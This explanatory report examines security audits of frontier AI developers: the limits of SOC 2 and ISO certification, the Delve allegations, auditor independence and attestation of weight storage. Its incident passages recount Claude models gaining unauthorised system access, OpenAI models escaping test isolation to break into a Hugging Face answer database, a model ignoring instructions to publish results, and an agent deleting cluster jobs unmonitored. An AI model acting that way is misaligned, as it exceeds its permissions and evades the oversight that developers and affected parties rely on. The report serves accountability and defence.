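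The same report describes a second failure on these platforms. For eleven months, a setting meant for internal use switched off the biological filters for all the contractors' traffic, along with the log of what the filters would have flagged. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with this access. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. It admitted that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An auditor who started from that report's list of risks would have missed the platforms too.

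In two further cases the intruders were AI models. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to internet access that someone had mistakenly left open in an outside tester's environment. The company says its internal security did not contribute, but concedes that it had relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of that environment. An auditor could have checked whether anyone confirmed before each test that the environment was cut off from the internet, but only by visiting the tester or reading its records, which an audit of Anthropic's products would not normally include.

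OpenAI models without their usual safeguards escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The models were being tested on their hacking ability, and Hugging Face held the answers. No malicious person was involved, but a human attacker would also want to defeat the isolation of an internal research system. According to Anthropic, the models used a previously unknown vulnerability, so a routine scan for known flaws would not have found it. An auditor could still have asked what would stop or detect a model if the isolation failed.

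OpenAI dated the attack to 11 to 13 July, less than two weeks after the period of its latest SOC 2 report ended on 30 June. The auditor gave no opinion on July and may not have examined the research environment, so the timing does not show that the audit failed. If OpenAI keeps to its yearly cycle, the next report will cover the attack's dates. Readers of that report can check whether the system description mentions the attack and, if not, whether the scope excludes research systems.

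Anthropic says that in April 2026 it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic already held certificates by then, so it had been certified while allowing wider access to the weights and looser limits on outgoing traffic than it later considered safe.

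### Has anyone stolen the weights of a closed model?

By December 2026, no developer of a leading closed model, meaning one whose weights it keeps to itself, had publicly confirmed a theft of those weights from its own systems. The leaks at Meta and Mistral that RAND cited involved weights the companies had already shared with outsiders, so even a perfect audit of the companies' own servers would not have prevented the leaks. Meta had given its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted the files online in March 2023. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model in January 2024.

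The lack of a confirmed theft is some evidence that the defences work, mainly against thieves who would publish or sell the weights. Somebody would probably recognise the model, as people did with LLaMA and Mistral's model. A state that ran a stolen model in secret would be harder to detect, so the lack of a confirmed theft is much weaker evidence that the defences keep states out.

Companies can also miss what happens on their own machines. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Monitoring covered neither the agent nor the employee who had started the task. Anthropic found out only because the jobs disappeared, a clue that a thief copying a file might not leave. The company believes the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

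Companies that detect a break-in may not report it. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018), a study of companies listed in the United States, cites industry estimates that actual breaches outnumber reported ones by a factor of 3 to 30. That range is too wide to use for correcting the reported counts, but the study gives a plausible motive for staying quiet, which is that customers and investors can see a breach as a sign that a company lacks internal control.

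A 2023 intrusion at OpenAI stayed out of the news for more than a year. Transformer gives a more recent example, in which an unreleased OpenAI model ignored instructions and posted its test results on the public site GitHub. OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later, though no law required it to.

The legal duties leave large gaps. SB 53, for example, exempts thefts of weights that cause none of the harms it lists. Mackenzie Arnold, a commentator quoted by Transformer, thought even the Hugging Face attack "(seemingly)" fell outside the reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois. Large developers must send California regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but legislators dropped a plan to publish the summaries after companies objected.

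A lack of reported thefts can be weak evidence that the risk is low, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that five developers each faced a 10% chance of having model weights stolen every year for three years. If every theft became public, the chance of hearing about none would be about 21%, so hearing of none would be fairly good evidence that the real risk was lower. If only one theft in five became public, the chance would be 74%. At the same disclosure rate, it would be 94% if the annual risk were 2%, so an outsider who had heard of no thefts could hardly tell the two levels of risk apart.

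### What incident reports would need to include

Better incident reports could show whether auditors miss weaknesses because they examine the wrong systems or because they test the right ones badly. A useful report would include which control failed, what system it protected, how long the failure lasted and who noticed it. It would also include whether an audit had covered that system, and whether the auditor had tested the control and passed it. After fixing the weakness, a company could publish most of this without helping the next attacker.

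Anthropic's account of the contractor incident already includes several of these details, including the type of flaw, the duration, the outside tip and the response time, but it leaves out how the incident relates to the company's audits. Customers would have reason to question the tests if an auditor had tested the platform and found nothing, or to ask for a wider scope if no auditor had looked at it.

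Certifiers could collect the same information. HITRUST requires organisations to report breaches in the environments it has certified, and for its most demanding certificate, assessors must also ask about breaches a year after the assessment. If SOC 2 auditors and ISO certifiers reported incidents to a common register, researchers could compare the same companies before and after certification, which would reduce the selection problem. The register would also need to include incidents outside the certified systems, or a company could improve its record by narrowing the scope of its certification.

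A register would help most with ordinary breaches, because there are thousands of companies to compare. Only about a dozen companies develop the leading AI models, and thefts of weights should be rare, so statistics are unlikely to show whether audits prevent them. Detailed reports on individual failures and near misses would be more useful. Customers and regulators could demand a wider audit scope if most failures were in systems that no auditor had examined, or harder tests if most were in controls that had passed.

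## Who pays the auditor, and what can be made public

The company being audited usually chooses the auditor, pays the bill and decides who may read the report, so outsiders need a reason beyond the certificate to believe that the auditor was strict. If a control fails soon after an auditor passed it, customers who see only the certificate can't tell whether the auditor was unlucky, careless or too eager to keep a client.

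### The incentive to please a client

Accountants are not allowed to accept an audit fee that depends on the result, but a client who dislikes an opinion can hire another auditor the next year. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $50,000 a year from a client and expects to keep that client for five more years unless it gives an unfavorable opinion. An honest unfavorable opinion would cost the firm $250,000. If a false opinion had a 2% chance of being discovered, a firm that cared only about money would stay honest only if discovery would cost it more than $12.5 million. If the chance were 20%, the threshold would be $1.25 million. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

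Auditors can also be lenient without lying. They have to decide whether an exception is minor, whether another control makes up for it and how hard to look for a missing server. An auditor who hopes to be rehired next year may give the client the benefit of the doubt each time.

An auditor who specialises in leading AI developers will find it hard to avoid depending on one of them. According to Brundage and colleagues, a client's fees in other fields usually threaten an auditor's independence once they reach 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly total. If all its clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. Only about a dozen companies develop the leading models, so the auditor would have to work for most of them. Even assessors who charge nothing depend on developers, because they need a developer's permission to examine its next model.

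### Licences, peer reviews and accreditation

Most US states let only licensed accounting firms carry out SOC examinations, according to an AICPA alert relayed in Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments*. State boards can discipline firms that break the rules. Customers can look up an auditor's licence if they know who the auditor is, but OpenAI's portal doesn't show the auditor's name to visitors without a login, though publishing it would have little downside for OpenAI.

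Accounting firms also review each other's work, normally every three years. The reviewer reads a sample of a firm's files and judges whether the firm followed professional standards. A firm with serious problems may have to change its procedures or let an outsider check its completed audits. Firms usually choose and pay their own reviewers, so the reviewers also have an incentive to please their clients. AICPA specialists re-examine some reviewers' conclusions, as Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains.

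For ISO certificates, an accreditation body examines the certifier's files and watches its auditors at work. It can suspend a certifier that does poor work. Certifiers without accreditation can still sell certificates, so a customer should look for the accreditor's mark.

Many companies now use a software vendor's compliance platform to collect evidence for an audit, and the vendor often introduces them to an auditor. An auditor that gets most of its clients this way has to please the vendor as well as the client. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists several threats to independence under the AICPA's code: reliance on one vendor for referrals, deadlines set by the vendor, and packages in which the vendor sets the audit fee. Auditors are also responsible for what vendors promise on their behalf, such as a "100% pass rate".

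### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous author accused one such platform, the American start-up Delve, of faking compliance. In *Delve*, deepdelver (2026) claimed to work for one of the start-up's clients. After an email told a few hundred of Delve's clients that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports, employees of several of these companies compared their experiences.

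According to deepdelver, Delve gave clients ready-made evidence to accept, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. deepdelver also alleges that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions, and that audit firms signed them without checking anything independently. If so, Delve in effect carried out the audits it was helping clients prepare for.

Another allegation is that deepdelver's employer could publish a trust page, already filled with security measures, before doing any work. The page allegedly listed a penetration test and data recovery exercises that the company never carried out, and the list had not changed when the company finished the process.

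Delve denied the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve said it was an automation platform and did not issue compliance reports. It attributed similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. The Tech (2026), a student newspaper at MIT, reported that on 3 April Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selective screenshots. Delve had also left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. The Tech described this as a removal, while one founder called it "parting ways".

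Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, had stopped any automation that interacted with audits, and offered all active customers free new audits. These steps suggest that Delve saw problems with some of its auditors, but they are not an admission that it fabricated evidence.

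No court or regulator seems to have published a finding. In June 2026, the AICPA's ethics page carried a notice that the institute was looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor whose description fits Delve. The AICPA said it would act against members who had broken professional standards and could refer unlicensed firms to state boards, but it did not say that anyone had broken those standards.

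Delve's clients included AI suppliers, though apparently none of the leading model developers. deepdelver names Lovable, whose product writes software from a user's instructions, and Bland, which sells AI telephone agents. Lovable and two other AI companies, Wispr Flow and 11x, said they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc. LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to models from many developers, also left and planned to get new certifications through another company, according to TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*. LiteLLM had recently had a malware incident, which TechCrunch does not attribute to Delve. The departures don't confirm the allegations, since a client may leave simply because its own customers no longer trust the certificate.

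The case matters to larger developers because their products may pass through suppliers like LiteLLM. A developer that accepts a supplier's SOC 2 report without question could rely on tests that nobody carried out. *The Delve Scandal*, a law firm note on Mondaq, says such practices are probably not the norm, but that nobody can tell how common they are. It advises customers to ask who performed the audit and to be suspicious when dozens of companies all report no incidents.

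The AICPA has since changed its advice to peer reviewers, warning them in May 2026 that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. An auditor could give 200 clients the same report, and any one copy might look convincing. If an auditor's timelines look unreasonably short, reviewers may now compare about five reports from different partners in the firm. Reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests can lead to a finding that the firm did not follow professional standards. Comparing reports should catch copied ones, but not a tailored report by an auditor who chose to overlook a problem.

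### Does it matter who pays?

The strongest evidence that payment affects findings comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons a year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. Half, chosen at random, had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from an independent agency repeated a sample of the readings without warning, and the auditors knew that the chance of a check was 20%. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

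At plants that still hired their own auditors, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely. The same auditors reported more truthfully under this arrangement than at plants that paid them directly, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

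Gujarat already had rules that resemble the checks on SOC 2 auditors. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, firms could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. These rules were evidently not enough when hardly anyone checked the results. Plants often paid less for an audit than the required measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

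Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors and how much came from the random checks. A chimney's emissions are also easier to check than a company's security. But parts of a security audit could be rechecked in the same way. For example, a second team could export the access permissions on the weight servers again and compare them with the auditor's list.

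Credit ratings offer weaker evidence from a field closer to auditing. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### Changing the terms for AI auditors

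Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine, and they want lead auditors to own no shares in those companies. Disclosure would let readers give less weight to a favourable opinion from a firm that gets half its income from the developer it audits, but it would not remove the firm's reason to be lenient.

Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction. An auditor who hopes to join OpenAI, for example, has a reason to avoid upsetting it. But few people understand these systems well, and many of them have worked for a developer or own shares in one. The proposal would therefore let recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties.

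To remove the dependence itself, somebody else has to pay or at least choose the auditor. Brundage and colleagues list several candidates:

- Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have good reason to want accurate audits. But they care about losses they have to pay for, and much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on people with no claim against the developer.
- A regulator could collect fees and assign auditors, much as in Gujarat. This would probably need a new law.
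- The industry could pay a levy into a common fund. The fund's managers would need independence from the companies that supply the money.
- Business customers could pay for audits, though they would mainly want to know about their own data.

Brundage and colleagues do not favor any one of these options, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. They consider insurers and regulators especially promising. Two of the authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in insurance for AI. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, that company and employees of leading AI companies helped fund AVERI, the non-profit Brundage founded to promote AI audits. These ties do not make the argument for insurers wrong.

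Brundage and colleagues want an overseer of auditors modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created the PCAOB after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. An AI equivalent would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their credentials. It could also give a second auditor the same access to see whether both reach the same conclusion. These powers go well beyond those of a register like California's, which can remove auditors but does not test their work in this way.

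An overseer can also publish figures on audit quality. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the PCAOB found significantly fewer cases of auditors gathering too little evidence in its 2025 inspections than in 2024. Such a drop can have several causes, including which audits the PCAOB chose to inspect, but customers of AI companies have no comparable figures for SOC 2.

Combining an overseer with random repeat checks looks more promising than disclosure or cooling-off periods, because it resembles what worked in Gujarat. Companies could start without a new law by letting an outside body choose their auditor from an approved list and by paying a second team to repeat a few tests.

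### What a public summary could contain

Even a fully independent auditor has to decide what to make public. A thief could use a finding such as "the limit on outgoing data does not apply to the backup network in building two" to choose where to start. A statement that "controls operated effectively" is safe to publish, but readers can't learn from it which controls the auditor tested or which attackers those controls might stop.

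Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that the summary was fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. In the METR and Redwood pilot, by contrast, OpenAI made the final decision on redactions.

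A more informative summary could still fit on one page. The table gives an example for an invented developer.

| Line | Example entry | What an attacker would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Name of the firm; chosen and paid by the company; 9% of the firm's yearly fees; second year | Which firm may hold details worth stealing, so the firm needs strong security too |
| Scope | All known copies of released and unreleased weights in training, research, internal use, customer service and backups; one cloud partner's buildings not inspected | That one partner has had less scrutiny, but not which one |
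| Attackers considered | Criminal groups with up to $1 million, and employees with ordinary access; states not considered | That the company does not claim to stop states, which they probably assume already |
| Tests made | Export of every permission on weight storage; six-week red team exercise starting from an engineer's account, with the goal of copying a dummy weight file | The general approach, but not the routes tried or what set off an alarm |
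| Result | The red team copied the file once; after repairs, a second attempt by the same route failed | That a route existed, but not where it was |
| Open findings | Critical: 0; high: 1; medium: 6; oldest high finding open for 40 days | That at least one serious weakness remains, which might encourage them to search quickly |
| Withheld material | Three passages; the auditor confirms that none changes the conclusions | Almost nothing |
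| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier after a break-in, a new login system or a move of the weights | Roughly when the next audit will take place |

The count of open findings is the most sensitive item to publish. A company could delay publishing it for a short, fixed period while it repairs high-severity weaknesses or adds temporary protections. If repairs take longer, the company should publish the count anyway, because otherwise it could hide a neglected problem indefinitely.

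Auditors would need a shared definition of severity. A finding could be critical if one of the named attackers could copy a complete set of weights using that flaw alone, and high if the attacker would need one more weakness. Without such a definition, a lenient auditor could call the same flaw medium, or merge five flaws into one. Readers should also consider the number of findings alongside the tests performed, because finding nothing in six weeks of attacks is better evidence of security than finding nothing in two days of interviews.

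The expiry conditions cover changes after the audit. If the company moved its weights to a new data centre in February, the summary would lapse then instead of in June. Someone would have to report the move, so the auditor's contract should require the company to do it.

This summary would give criminals little they could use, and states could probably learn more from job advertisements or former employees. The main risk to the developer would be embarrassment, because a company that publishes one high-severity finding may look worse than a competitor that publishes none of its findings. Developers would therefore be more willing to adopt the format together or under a legal requirement.

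### Evidence that a machine can check

Hardware attestation lets an outsider verify some facts without reading a confidential report or trusting the auditor's account of them. It usually works as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and vouches for the matching public key, which outsiders use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the machine starts, it calculates a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of the software it loads. Even a small change to the software produces a different hash.
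3. An outsider sends the machine a random number, so that it can't answer with an old statement.
4. The chip signs a statement containing the hash, the random number and usually a new public encryption key. Only the protected software on that machine holds the key for decryption.
5. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with those of approved software.
6. If everything matches, the outsider can encrypt data so that only the approved software on that machine can read it.

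A developer can protect its weights in the same way, by encrypting them and having a key server release the decryption key only to machines that prove they are running approved software. An administrator could then no longer copy the weights elsewhere just by running a modified program. Anyone who can add programs to the approved list could still do so, so the list needs strict controls too.

Apple uses attestation to protect users' data in Private Cloud Compute, a service it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. The phone sends a request only to servers that prove they are running software listed in a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove or change old ones without leaving evidence. It also publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it, though they still have to find any flaws. The log does not show who can copy Apple's model weights.

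In 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a paper on confidential inference, with a design that protects model weights as well as users' data. Both stay encrypted except inside protected environments that can prove what software they are running. The paper is a design study and doesn't show that Claude normally runs this way. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips and is meant to keep users' requests hidden even from Google. Like Apple's service, it mainly addresses customers' questions about personal data.

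The protection is weaker against someone who can touch the machine. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published several attacks in which they placed a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory. Some of the attacks extracted the keys that chips use to sign attestations, so an attacker could forge proof that a machine was running approved software. Chip makers generally do not promise protection against such physical attacks. A remote attacker could not use these methods, but a bribed technician might, so attestation still depends on guards, locked server rooms and checks on staff.

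For weights, a valid statement can show that a particular machine was running approved software when it answered. If the software also hashes the weights it loads, the statement can identify the model. The statement can't show that the approved software has no flaws, that nobody copied the weights before the system was in place, or that no other copies exist.

A developer could add a line to the public summary such as "96% of machines that can decrypt weights proved today that they run software listed in our public log." Outsiders could check the statements from those machines, but an auditor would still have to establish how many such machines there are in total.
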